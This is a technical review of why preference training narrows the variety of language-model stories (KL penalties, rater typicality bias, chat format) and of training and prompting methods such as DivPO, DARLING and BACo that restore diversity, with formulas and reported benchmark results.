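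Even a small difference in reward changes the odds a lot. At $\beta=0.1$, a gap of 0.3 multiplies them by 20, although under the Bradley–Terry model readers would prefer the better story only 57% of the time. At $\beta=0.01$, the same gap multiplies the odds by about ten trillion. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give an example with $\beta=0.001$, a value they describe as common, where a gap of only 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than $10^{43}$.

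If the submarine story scores 0.3 higher, the two stories are equally likely when $\beta=0.3/\ln 4$, or about 0.22. With a larger $\beta$, the lighthouse story stays more common. At $\beta=0.1$ the submarine story is five times as likely, and at $\beta=0.01$ the lighthouse story almost never appears. A weak penalty can therefore make a rare story that scores well common, but only by nearly eliminating a common one that scores slightly worse.

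### Whether the goal or the KL term is at fault

Researchers disagree about whether this formula is the main cause of mode collapse. The dispute is about the direction of the KL divergence, which isn't symmetric. Standard preference training uses the reverse divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,p]$, and many researchers blame this choice for mode collapse. The reverse divergence averages over the stories that the trained model $\pi$ writes, so it heavily penalizes stories that are very unlikely under the target distribution $p$, but only lightly penalizes leaving out likely ones. The forward divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[p\,\|\,\pi]$, averages over the target's stories, so it heavily penalizes leaving out likely ones.

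GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition holds only for a model too simple to match its target. A single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks will fit one peak under the reverse divergence and spread across both under the forward one. A flexible model can match both peaks under either divergence. But if the target has only one peak, a perfectly trained model will also have only one.

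Switching the penalty to the forward direction doesn't solve the problem either. The target becomes $\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda-r(y))$, where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one, but equally good stories still keep the odds they had relative to each other in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that variety depends mainly on $\beta$, the rewards and the reference model's probabilities. In the later conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, they are a little more cautious and call the penalty's role "more nuanced" than the usual intuition.

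Dymetman defends the target, at least for pass-or-fail rewards. As $\beta$ shrinks, the target approaches the base model with every failing output removed. The passing outputs keep their relative odds, so nothing of value is lost. But a real network usually can't match this distribution. It can easily learn to write one passing output repeatedly, but to spread its probability correctly over all of them, it has to coordinate its choices at every word.

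One of Dymetman's examples has five possible outputs, three of which pass. One model passes 93% of the time and stays close to the ideal spread. Another passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. The more varied model scores better under the reverse-KL objective at $\beta=0.1$, but the published probabilities imply that the ranking reverses when $\beta$ falls below about 0.064, because the five-point gain in pass rate then outweighs the loss of variety.

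Dymetman also trained a tiny model to write strings of three symbols, where a string passes if its first and last symbols match. The model's last symbol depended only on the middle one, so the model couldn't reproduce the ideal target, which spreads its probability over nine strings. At $\beta=0.2$ the model put 97% of its probability on the three strings that repeat one symbol throughout, and at $\beta=0.1$ it put 97% on one of them.

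Fitting the same kind of model to the target with the forward divergence preserved more variety, but only 39% of its strings passed, barely more than the base model's 35%. The forward divergence therefore doesn't fully solve the problem when the model is too limited to match the target. The training process also contributes to collapse. At small $\beta$, even a model flexible enough to match the target collapsed, because early training strongly rewarded a higher pass rate.

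GX-Chen and colleagues disagree with Dymetman partly because their ideals differ. GX-Chen and colleagues want every good answer to be likely, so they count a target as collapsed if it preserves the reference model's odds of a thousand to one between two good answers. Dymetman wants the target to preserve those odds. Studies that compare a trained model with its base model measure losses relative to the base. If all good stories earned the same reward, the target would cause no such loss among them.

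However, reward models for writing rarely give two stories exactly the same score. With graded scores and a small $\beta$, the target itself concentrates on the highest-scoring stories, so GX-Chen and colleagues' explanation fits ordinary preference training better. Dymetman's explanation fits training with a checker that only reports whether a story met its constraints.

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that both mechanisms matter. They trained a three-billion-parameter model to answer with either 1 or 2 at random and gave both answers the same reward. The target keeps the original model's odds of each answer, yet by the end of all but one of the standard runs, the model gave only one answer. In most runs that answer was 1, which the original model had preferred. The runs that ended with only 2 can't have followed the target, because the target makes 1 more likely.

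Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on open-ended requests with a graded reward narrowed its writing much less. The mean embedding distance fell from 0.220 to 0.193 or 0.192, depending on the algorithm, while the n-gram measure rose. The experiment was short and the model had already been through post-training, so the result may understate how much diversity a full training sequence removes.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a third diagnosis, that maximizing average reward creates the pressure toward collapse and the KL penalty only opposes it. This is consistent with the odds formula, in which the reward gap shifts the odds toward the higher-reward story and a larger $\beta$ weakens that effect.

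In practice, training may not pursue the stated objective. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines how software estimates the KL penalty from sampled outputs. The method GRPO made popular gives a systematically wrong direction for each training step. With another method, the penalty's effect on the training steps averages out to zero. In theory that should be like training without a penalty, but in the paper's experiments it often made training unstable. The experiments used reasoning tasks, and DPO doesn't estimate a penalty this way. But a GRPO run's stated $\beta$ is an unreliable guide to how much variety the penalty will protect.

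### Raters prefer familiar text

If the reward measures only quality, the odds formula leaves equally good stories at their original odds. But in *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that human raters also favour text that feels familiar, a tendency they call typicality bias. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to like things they have seen before and to judge text as truer and better when it is easy to process.

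They model the bias by splitting the reward into real quality and familiarity:

$$r(x,y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x).$$

The reference model's probability stands in for familiarity, since a model trained on a vast body of text gives high probability to typical text. The number $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon(x)$ is a term that depends only on the prompt and so makes no difference between two answers. Inserting this reward into the formula for the ideal result gives

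$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

When two stories are equally good, preference training raises the odds of the more familiar one, because familiarity is the only remaining difference between them. If $\alpha=\beta$, the exponent is 2, and odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1. If $\alpha$ is three times $\beta$, they become 256 to 1.

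#### Evidence for the bias

The main evidence in *Verbalized Sampling* comes from HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers tested whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful in 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the reference model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. Raising an answer's typicality relative to its rival from one standard deviation below average to one above increased its chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

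They also measured how often five base models gave a higher probability to the preferred answer in four preference datasets, and the figures ranged from 52% to 62%. For UltraFeedback, which supplied the preferences for CS4's DPO model, the range was 58% to 60%. GPT-4 made the judgements in UltraFeedback, so a bias toward typical text isn't limited to human raters.

Neither test fully separates familiarity from quality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and a rambling or ungrammatical answer is both less probable and less helpful. Some of the estimated bias may therefore be a reasonable preference for better writing. HelpSteer also consists of general requests, so it doesn't show how strongly readers of fiction favour familiar plots.

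The size of the effect is also uncertain. The researchers estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 650-token story, the estimate of 0.57 corresponds to an $\alpha$ of only about 0.0009 in the formula. Odds of 4 to 1 would then become 4.05 to 1 at $\beta=0.1$ and about 13 to 1 at $\beta=0.001$. So the bias could matter a great deal when the KL penalty is very weak, but the published estimates don't show that it is the main cause of mode collapse in stories.

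#### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, called verbalized sampling, that needs no further training. The user asks for five stories, each with its probability, instead of one. They reason that a collapsed model gives its most typical response to any request, and that the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied set of answers. Asking for a plain list should also help, although the model then has no instruction to reflect how common each answer is.

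They tested this idea by asking models to name a US state. GPT-4.1 concentrated on a few states when it gave one answer at a time. When it listed states with probabilities, the probabilities were much closer to how often each state appears as an answer in a large collection of web text, and the KL divergence fell from 0.54 to 0.14. The researchers call this a toy task, and a model might simply know that people often mention California.

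For stories, models including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 30 continuations of each book passage. The table in this section gives averages over the models. Diversity is the mean embedding distance times 100, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored quality out of 100.

| Request | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| One story | 22.2 | 59.3 |
| Five stories in a list | 29.6 | 56.9 |
| Five stories with probabilities | 34.7 | 56.5 |
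| Five with probabilities, after reasoning | 38.2 | 57.4 |
| Five with probabilities, over several turns | 36.0 | 59.0 |

Asking for probabilities produced more variety than asking for a plain list, which supports the method. But the list alone produced about 60% of the gain from the method's basic version. When a model writes five stories in one response, the earlier ones are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them whether or not it has access to its original distribution.

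The effect on quality depended on the model. With the basic version, Llama 3.1 70B's quality score fell from 43.8 to 37.8, while the score for OpenAI's o3 rose slightly, from 70.7 to 71.5. Users can also ask for answers with a probability below a stated threshold, and lowering that threshold made the answers more varied.

People also noticed a difference, but a smaller one. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated pairs of stories an average of 2.74 with ordinary requests, 2.76 with lists and 3.06 with verbalized sampling. The list prompt greatly increased embedding distance, but readers found its stories barely more varied than those from ordinary requests. The part of the gain that came from asking for probabilities is more convincing, because readers noticed it.

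### One reward for many tastes

Readers also disagree about what makes a good story, and a single reward handles disagreement poorly. Suppose that 60% of readers prefer the cloud story from the earlier dragon example, while 40% prefer the knight story. The Bradley–Terry model turns this split into a reward gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. If the reference model writes both equally often, the ideal trained model writes them with odds of

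$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta=1$ the model writes the cloud story 60% of the time, which matches the share of readers who prefer it. At $\beta=0.1$ it writes the cloud story 98% of the time, so the other 40% of readers almost never get the story they prefer. This happens even though the reward model predicts the readers' choices exactly, because training maximizes the reward instead of reproducing the split.

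Xiao and colleagues named this problem preference collapse in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024). As *Verbalized Sampling* summarizes their result, the KL-penalized objective tends to amplify common, majority-style responses. Better reward models alone wouldn't fix this, because the bias comes from how training uses the reward. Collecting more opinions would measure the split more accurately but wouldn't remove the bias either.

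Preference collapse can occur only when the data records disagreement. If one reader judges each pair of stories, the data doesn't show how other readers would have chosen. The preferences for CS4's DPO model all came from GPT-4, so its training data left out differences in human taste before DPO began.

Typicality bias can make preference collapse worse. If most readers slightly prefer the familiar story, they favour the same story the reference model already tends to produce. Both then make the trained model less likely to write the unusual stories that other readers want.

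### The chat format

Preference training causes only part of the narrowing. Chat models receive requests in a fixed format, with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found that this format alone makes outputs more alike.

Five instruction-trained models received the same 512 story prompts, once in the chat format and once as plain text, and wrote ten stories per prompt. The mean embedding distance between stories was 18% to 37% higher with plain text. On another story task, ROCStory, the difference was larger for every model. One of the five, Tulu 3 8B SFT, had been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but not preference training, so preference training isn't necessary for a model to acquire this sensitivity to format.

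In another test, the researchers asked for 1,024 random news items. With plain prompts the topics included sport, health and politics, but in the chat format nearly all the items were about science. Replacing the chat format's special markers with meaningless ones restored little of the variety. Even the plain words "user" and "assistant" reduced variety, so the models seem to respond to the layout of a conversation and not just to particular markers.

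Leaving out the chat format has a drawback. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model with and without the format and measured how varied its output was and how well it followed constraints.

| Format in training | Format in use | Story diversity | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 0.425 | 30.9% |
| Chat | Plain | 0.551 | 16.5% |
| Plain | Plain | 0.526 | 31.4% |

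A model trained on chats and then prompted with plain text wrote more varied stories, but its IFEval score fell by almost half, to slightly below the base model's 18.0%. It seems to have partly stopped treating the prompt as an instruction. For a writer with a long list of requirements, that would outweigh the added variety. Training on plain text as well avoided the drop in IFEval score and kept most of the variety on this task. But on the two other story tasks, it gave only 4% to 9% more variety than the chat format.

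The comparison counts all stories, usable or not, so some of the extra variety from plain prompts may come from outputs nobody would want. The result also suggests that some of the apparent effect of SFT on the continued *New Yorker* stories may be due to format.

### Fewer choices for the next word

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the narrowing as a model writes. Their branching factor is the effective number of choices for each token:

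$$B(x)=\exp\!\left(\frac{H(Y\mid x)}{N}\right).$$

Here $H(Y\mid x)$ is the entropy of the model's outputs for prompt $x$, a measure of how unpredictable they are, and $N$ is their length in tokens. The branching factor is closely related to the self-perplexity in CS4, but Yang and colleagues tracked how it changes over the course of an output.

One study compared base and post-trained models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families on tasks that included creative writing, news and multiple-choice questions. Post-training reduced the branching factor, the effective number of choices for each next token, by a factor of two to five overall. At the beginning of an output, it sometimes fell from 12 to 1.2. Five tokens with 12 choices each would allow about 249,000 different openings, compared with two or three at 1.2 choices each. Because later events have to follow from the opening, fewer choices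 there could narrow the whole story.

The branching factor usually fell further as the text grew, even in base models, so post-training does not cause all of the decline. Each sentence also limits what can sensibly follow. When the researchers inserted unexpected text, the branching factor rose again.

Yang and colleagues also varied how much information the prompt contained, for example by adding banned words or worked examples. A more complex prompt mainly changed where the branching factor started and how quickly it fell. Curves for the same task then converged to roughly the same level. If story constraints work similarly, a long list would narrow the opening more than the later text. This would fit CS4's finding that overall self-perplexity changed little between 7 and 39 constraints. But a banned word is much simpler than a required plot event, and a model can word a fixed plot in many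 ways.

These comparisons set base models against fully post-trained ones, so they don't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training. CS4 found almost no difference in self-perplexity between its SFT and DPO models. The large drop that Yang and colleagues measured may therefore come mostly from SFT, at least in models like OLMo.

### Whether the lost variety can come back

Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training steers a model toward narrow paths that already existed in the base model. To test this, they gave base models a short opening in the style of a post-trained model, such as "Sure". The base models' branching factor then dropped quickly without any training, meaning their output became more predictable. Different wording might likewise make a post-trained model's output more varied.

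The most direct evidence that much of the variety survives preference training comes from Tulu 3 70B, whose developers released a version from each training stage. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that its diversity with ordinary requests fell from 22.5% for the base model to 5.3% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, the DPO model reached about 15%, two thirds of the base model's level. The placeholder experiment with character names by Mozo Quesada and colleagues also suggests this.

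Changing the sampling settings helps much less. In D K and Hatzel's study, a higher temperature hardly affected the DPO and final versions of Olmo 3. Yun and colleagues found that a higher temperature increased variety much less in the chat format than with plain prompts. Asking a model in the chat format to be creative raised the distance between stories only from 0.329 to 0.343, compared with 0.477 for a plain prompt.

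Variety can remain in a model even when raising the temperature fails to bring it out. Suppose that at a temperature of 1.0, a model names its hero Elias 999 times in a thousand and Ruth once. Raising the temperature to 1.4 reduces the odds from 999 to 1 to about 139 to 1, so Ruth still appears in fewer than 1% of stories. It also makes mistakes more likely throughout the rest of the text. A new prompt can change the underlying odds, for instance by asking for a second story after the model has already used Elias.

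In principle, preference training never reduces a story's probability to exactly zero, but a plot is effectively lost to a writer if no reasonable prompt or number of drafts produces it. In the Tulu result, a third of the base model's diversity was not recovered, though some of that third may have been incoherent text. To test whether good plots were lost, researchers could collect ones from the SFT model that no longer appear in the DPO model's ordinary drafts, then check whether verbalized sampling brings them back.

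## Methods that keep diversity while training for quality

Verbalized sampling recovers some variety from a finished model by changing the prompt. Other methods change the training to make a model's stories more varied, by altering the pairs of answers, the weight of each pair, the reward or the KL penalty. A few use the base model to write part of the text. Most of these experiments start from a chat model that has already been through preference training, so they show that further training can add variety, but not that the same changes would have prevented the original loss.

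### Choosing rarer winners

For DPO, researchers often pair the highest-scoring answer to a prompt, as the winner, with the lowest-scoring one, as the loser. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary DPO loss and changes only how the pairs are chosen. In its method, DivPO, the model generates a pool of answers to each prompt and a reward model scores them. The winner is the most unusual answer among those scoring near the top, and the loser is the most common answer among those scoring near the bottom.

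A threshold, set as a percentage of the range of scores, determines the size of the two groups. If the stories for a prompt score between 2 and 10, a threshold of 30% puts every story that scores at least 7.6 in the top group. If a lighthouse story scores 10 and a rarer submarine story scores 8, the submarine story can be chosen. With a threshold of zero, the lighthouse story is chosen, as in DPO. The simplest measure of rarity is low probability under the model, so DivPO works against raters' bias toward familiar text.

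In one test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to invent a person and give their first name, city of birth and occupation in a strict data format. Across 10,000 outputs, an average of 24.1% of the valid values were distinct. Training on the model's newest outputs with DPO lowered this to 8.5%, while DivPO raised it to 54.1%. Both trained models almost always used the right format.

The gain for stories is much smaller. The paper's abstract reports a 74.6% increase in story diversity, but that figure comes from lists of five story keywords. To get full stories, Lanchantin and colleagues had the original Llama model write one paragraph from each list.

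| Source of the keywords | Different words in 16 stories | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, 10% threshold | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, 30% threshold | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, 50% threshold | 921 | 0.1528 |

With a 30% threshold, the stories had 15% more distinct words than those from DPO, and their quality score was 2.3% lower. The test measured diversity only in wording, so it doesn't show whether the plots also varied more.

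### Giving unusual winners more weight

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, kept the pairs and changed how much each one counts. They used Reddit prompts that had several human stories, with upvotes as the measure of quality. A story's deviation, $\delta$, is its average distance from the other stories for the same prompt. Their diversified DPO multiplies the loss for each pair by the deviation of the winner:

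$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DDPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\delta_w\log\sigma(\beta\log\rho_w-\beta\log\rho_l)\big].$$

Suppose the dragon prompt has four stories. Somebody kills the dragon in three of them, and the fourth is the cloud story from the earlier example. The killing stories are 0.2 from one another and 0.8 from the cloud story. Each killing story has a deviation of $(0.2+0.2+0.8)/3=0.4$, and the cloud story has a deviation of 0.8.

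Suppose the cloud story and one of the killing stories are each the preferred story in a pair. Before training, the ordinary loss is 0.69 for both pairs. Multiplying by the weights, 0.8 and 0.4, gives 0.55 for the cloud story and 0.28 for the killing story, so the cloud story has twice as much influence on the first training step. Its influence shrinks as the model learns to rank it above the other story in its pair. If the model still gives the killing story a 50% chance of winning its pair, the two pairs have equal influence once the cloud story's chance reaches 75%, because $0.8\times0.25=0.4\times0.5$.

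The weights matter most when readers disagree. If 60% of readers prefer the killing story to the cloud story, ordinary DPO trains the model to favor the killing story. With the weights, votes for the killing story total $0.6\times0.4=0.24$ and votes for the cloud story total $0.4\times0.8=0.32$, so the model learns to favor the cloud story, as if 57% of readers had chosen it. This protects minority tastes, but it would equally protect a story that is unusual only because it ignores the prompt.

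Chung and colleagues applied the same weight to odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which starts from a base model and needs no reference model. ORPO raises both the probability of the preferred story and its odds relative to the rejected one, and the weight multiplies both parts of the loss. They report that their best model, Llama 3.1 8B trained with diversified DPO, wrote stories about as varied as the human ones in the dataset and about as good as those by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Quality dropped when each prompt had too few stories, but better training stories or a small change to the loss could fix this.

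In a later test, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, used diversified DPO on Llama 3.1 8B with their own selection of Reddit prompts. The stories became more varied, but human evaluators rated their quality 1.79 out of five. Only 1.7% of the stories were complete, and 83% followed the prompt, compared with nearly 100% for the original model. Another model in the study also stopped finishing its stories after training on human fiction, so the training texts may have caused more of the problem than the method's weighting did.

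Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, extended the weight to four qualities of the winning answer:

$$w=\lambda_d\,\delta+\lambda_n\,\nu+\lambda_s\,\xi+\lambda_q\,\gamma.$$

The $\lambda$ values set how much each measure counts. Diversity $\delta$ is the deviation that Chung and colleagues used, and quality $\gamma$ is a reward model's score. Surprise $\xi$ is the answer's perplexity under another language model. Novelty $\nu$ is the absolute difference between how far apart the answer's words are in meaning and the usual value for that prompt. An answer whose words are unusually close in meaning can therefore count as novel too.

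Ismayilzada and colleagues trained on 42,058 pairs from psychological creativity tests, such as finding new uses for an object. They report high-quality answers that were more novel, diverse and surprising than those from ordinary DPO or GPT-4o. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) tested the method on stories. It raised the Vendi score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 2.9 to 3.9, but a judge model's rating of the stories' relevance to the prompt fell from 3.99 to 3.09 out of five. The surprise term may contribute to the drop in relevance, since a story that ignores its prompt is improbable given that prompt and so counts as surprising.

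### Multiplying quality by difference

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, put diversity into the reward. Their method, DARLING, builds on GRPO, which compares several drafts for the same prompt. A classifier sorts the drafts into groups with equivalent meanings. The reward for draft $i$ is

$$r_i=q_i\times d_i,$$

where $q_i$ is a reward model's quality score and $d_i$ is the share of the other drafts that differ from it in meaning.

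Suppose a model writes two equivalent lighthouse stories that each score 9, a submarine story that scores 7 and a circus story that scores 5. Ordinary GRPO reinforces the lighthouse stories, the only ones above the average of 7.5. Each lighthouse story differs from two of the other three stories, so DARLING reduces its reward to $9\times2/3=6$. The other stories keep their full scores. The average is now 6, so training reinforces only the submarine story.

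Li and colleagues trained on 10,000 general chat requests. AlpacaEval measures win rate on general requests, and EQ-Bench scores creative writing with a rating system like the one used in chess. The last column shows how many answers to the same prompt differ in meaning.

| Model and training | AlpacaEval | EQ-Bench | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
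| with GRPO | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| with DivPO | 43.5% | 639 | 4.34 |
| with DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
| with GRPO | 73.3% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| with DARLING | 80.4% | 1531 | 4.26 |

DARLING scored highest on both quality and variety. Li and colleagues attribute the higher quality to exploration, since a model that keeps trying different answers can find better ones. In the smaller model, DARLING raised variety only slightly above its starting level, but GRPO cut it by more than half.

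One of the paper's examples shows a side effect of DARLING. The user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets and says no explanation is necessary. The original 70B model answers "Amazon" four times. After DARLING, the model names Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each time with several sentences of reasons. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ. By that standard, a model can look more varied by adding explanations, even when the user has said they aren't needed.

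### Splitting the KL penalty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, left the reward alone and changed the penalty. The KL divergence equals the cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ minus the entropy $H(\pi)$. The cross-entropy is high when the model writes stories that the reference model finds improbable, and the entropy is high when the model spreads its probability widely. Standard training gives both the strength $\beta$. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy its own strength, $\alpha$:

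$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The ideal result is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\alpha\big).$$

If a model favors one of two equally good stories by 4 to 1, standard training preserves those odds, while training with $\alpha=2\beta$ reduces them to 2 to 1. But a larger $\alpha$ also weakens the effect of the reward. At $\beta=0.1$, a reward gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds of the better story by 20 under standard training, but by only 4.5 with $\alpha=0.2$. Too large an $\alpha$ therefore also makes bad stories more common.

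The change works like a higher temperature applied to whole stories. Ordinary temperature acts on each token separately, so a few unlikely tokens can ruin a story. In the paper's example, a DPO model at temperature 1.4 lapses into fragments of computer code partway through a two-sentence story about a doctor. A model trained with $\alpha=2\beta$ writes stories that vary the doctor's name and family and stay readable, though they are not always coherent.

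Slocum and colleagues report that their method balances quality and diversity better than DPO with a higher temperature, but the benefit seems to depend on the model. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the method with UltraFeedback preferences in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*. On Qwen2.5 7B, diversity rose from 37.3 to 40.8 on their scale while quality stayed at about 7.8 out of ten. On Llama 3.1 8B, diversity fell from 39.5 to 37.2 and quality from 7.7 to 6.7.

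Pan and colleagues proposed maximizing entropy subject to a minimum average quality. On the same Llama model, their main method scored 39.2 for diversity and 7.84 for quality, compared with 38.0 and 7.80 for standard preference training. The gain was small, and diversity was still no higher than before training.

### Bringing back the base model

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, avoid further training by having a base model and its chat version write a text together. This might combine the base model's diversity with the chat version's quality. Over ten answers to an open-ended request, the base version of Llama 3 8B gave an average of 8.1 different answers with a quality score of 1.3, while the chat version gave 2.6 with a score of 7.6.

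Wang and colleagues' method, BACo, chooses between the base model and the chat model at each token. One rule uses the base model when its most likely next token has a probability below a set threshold, because many continuations are then plausible. Another uses the chat model for punctuation and formatting. After "The keeper's name was", the base model might supply the name and the chat model the full stop. Raising the threshold has the base model write more of the text. Wang and colleagues report a 21.3% improvement over the best competing method on a combined measure of diversity and quality.

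BACo needs both models in memory. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu and colleagues removed that requirement by fine-tuning a chat model on 12,000 examples written with BACo, with tags around the passages that came from the base model. The chat model learned to insert the tags itself and to write more freely between them. In comparisons, human evaluators found its stories more creative than the original model's 70.3% of the time.

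The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B. To measure plot difference, a judge model reduces each story to a graph of characters and events, then estimates how many changes would turn one graph into another.

| Method | Vendi score | Plot difference | Relevance to prompt (1–5) | Writing quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 2.91 | 0.366 | 3.99 | 5.93 |
| BACo | 3.50 | 0.374 | 3.41 | 5.73 |
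| Creative Preference Optimization | 3.85 | 0.514 | 3.09 | 6.09 |
| CreativeInstruct | 4.75 | 0.545 | 3.39 | 6.65 |

Relevance to the prompt and coherence fell in all five models, relevance by 0.34 to 0.75 points, although the abstract reports a gain in diversity without a loss of quality. The writing score rose in four of the five. A writer with a long list of requirements would probably notice the loss of relevance first. BACo has a similar weakness, because it switches to the base model at points where the text could continue in many ways, and a required name or event may have to appear there.

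### Rewarding diversity only above a quality threshold

Two methods from 2026 give a diversity bonus only to drafts that are good enough. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos designed one of them, DivLM, specifically for stories. They first train a base model on novels and other fiction. They then restore much of the ability to follow instructions by adding 60% of the difference in parameters between the original chat and base models.

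After this, GRPO trains the model on groups of ten stories. The quality reward is the average of three yes-or-no checks: whether the story follows the prompt, whether it is complete and whether it is free of comments about the writing. A story that passes at least two checks also gets a diversity bonus of up to 1. The bonus is higher when the ten stories differ in genre, tone and style, and when few of the others share the story's names.

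| Llama 3.1 8B version | Average quality | Followed prompt | Variety of genre, tone and style | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.922 | 99.7% | 0.452 | 0.125 |
| Diversified DPO | 0.534 | 83.4% | 0.617 | 0.236 |
| DivLM, before GRPO | 0.742 | 99.5% | 0.557 | 0.174 |
| DivLM, final | 0.990 | 98.1% | 0.672 | 0.226 |

This study's distance scale gives values half as large as those elsewhere. Human stories for the same prompts had a distance of 0.297, so DivLM reached about three quarters of the human level. Much of its gain in quality came from finishing more stories (98.5%, up from 72.6%). Human evaluators rated its sets of stories 4.02 for quality and 3.87 for diversity, compared with 1.79 and 2.95 for diversified DPO.

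Both stages seem necessary, because GRPO alone raised the average diversity reward only from 0.378 to 0.447, while the full method raised it to 0.705. When Solati Dehkordi and Lampos replaced their bonus with embedding distance, that distance rose slightly further, but the stories became less varied in style than the original model's. This suggests that a bonus mainly increases the kind of variety it measures.

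*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents a second method, MoDA, which lets users switch variety on and off. During training, the system prompt assigns the model one of six numbered roles, such as "You are role 3", with no description of the role. Each draft earns a bonus for its distance from the most similar draft written under another role. After training, users can get varied answers by running the same request under different role numbers. Without a number, the model gives a single ordinary answer.

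A draft earns the bonus only if a reward model scores it above a threshold for that prompt. The threshold starts at the lowest score among five answers by the original model, then rises by a set fraction of the gap between their average and highest scores. Separate penalties discourage excessive length and switching languages, which would make drafts look different without making them more useful.

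These results are for Qwen3 8B without reasoning.

| Training | Embedding distance | IFEval | Average of seven ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.132 | 78.4% | 62.9% |
| DARLING, original data | 0.185 | 73.0% | 62.7% |
| DARLING, MoDA's data | 0.203 | 53.0% | 57.9% |
| DivPO | 0.274 | 77.3% | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.482 | 76.9% | 73.2% |

MoDA lost little on IFEval and gave more variety than any other method except training for diversity alone. Variants without the threshold did worse. Training for diversity alone made accuracy collapse when the model answered under its roles. A simple sum of quality and diversity either added little variety or reduced accuracy, depending on the weights.

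DivPO produced more variety than DARLING here, but DARLING was ahead in Li and colleagues' test. Each group's method did best in that group's own comparison, so the rankings are less certain than they appear in the tables. The choice of measure may matter even more. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that emotional arcs and types of opening still became more alike in models trained with diversity-preserving methods. A model could vary names and settings but still open every story with the weather and move from grief to hope.

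### When a diversity bonus rewards broken constraints

None of these studies tested whether its method keeps stories varied under dozens of constraints. The table shows the kinds of prompts each study used and any requirements a text had to meet to count toward the study's measure of variety.

| Method | Prompts in the tests | Condition for rewarding variety |
|---|---|---|
| DivPO | Five keywords; three facts in a fixed format | High reward-model score, or correct format |
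| Diversified DPO and ORPO | Single Reddit writing prompts | Must win its pair |
| Creative Preference Optimization | Short creativity tests | Must win its pair |
| DARLING | General requests, creative writing, mathematics | None, but quality multiplies the reward |
| Soft Preference Learning | Chat, mathematics, multiple choice | None |
| BACo | Chat, stories, checkable instructions | No training |
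| CreativeInstruct | Story prompts, mathematics | No diversity reward |
| DivLM | Single Reddit writing prompts | Two of three quality checks |
| MoDA | Open-ended requests, IFEval | Reward-model score above a threshold |

Even IFEval's prompts have only a few constraints. The MoDA scores above are for single answers without a role, so they don't show whether the varied answers follow constraints equally well.

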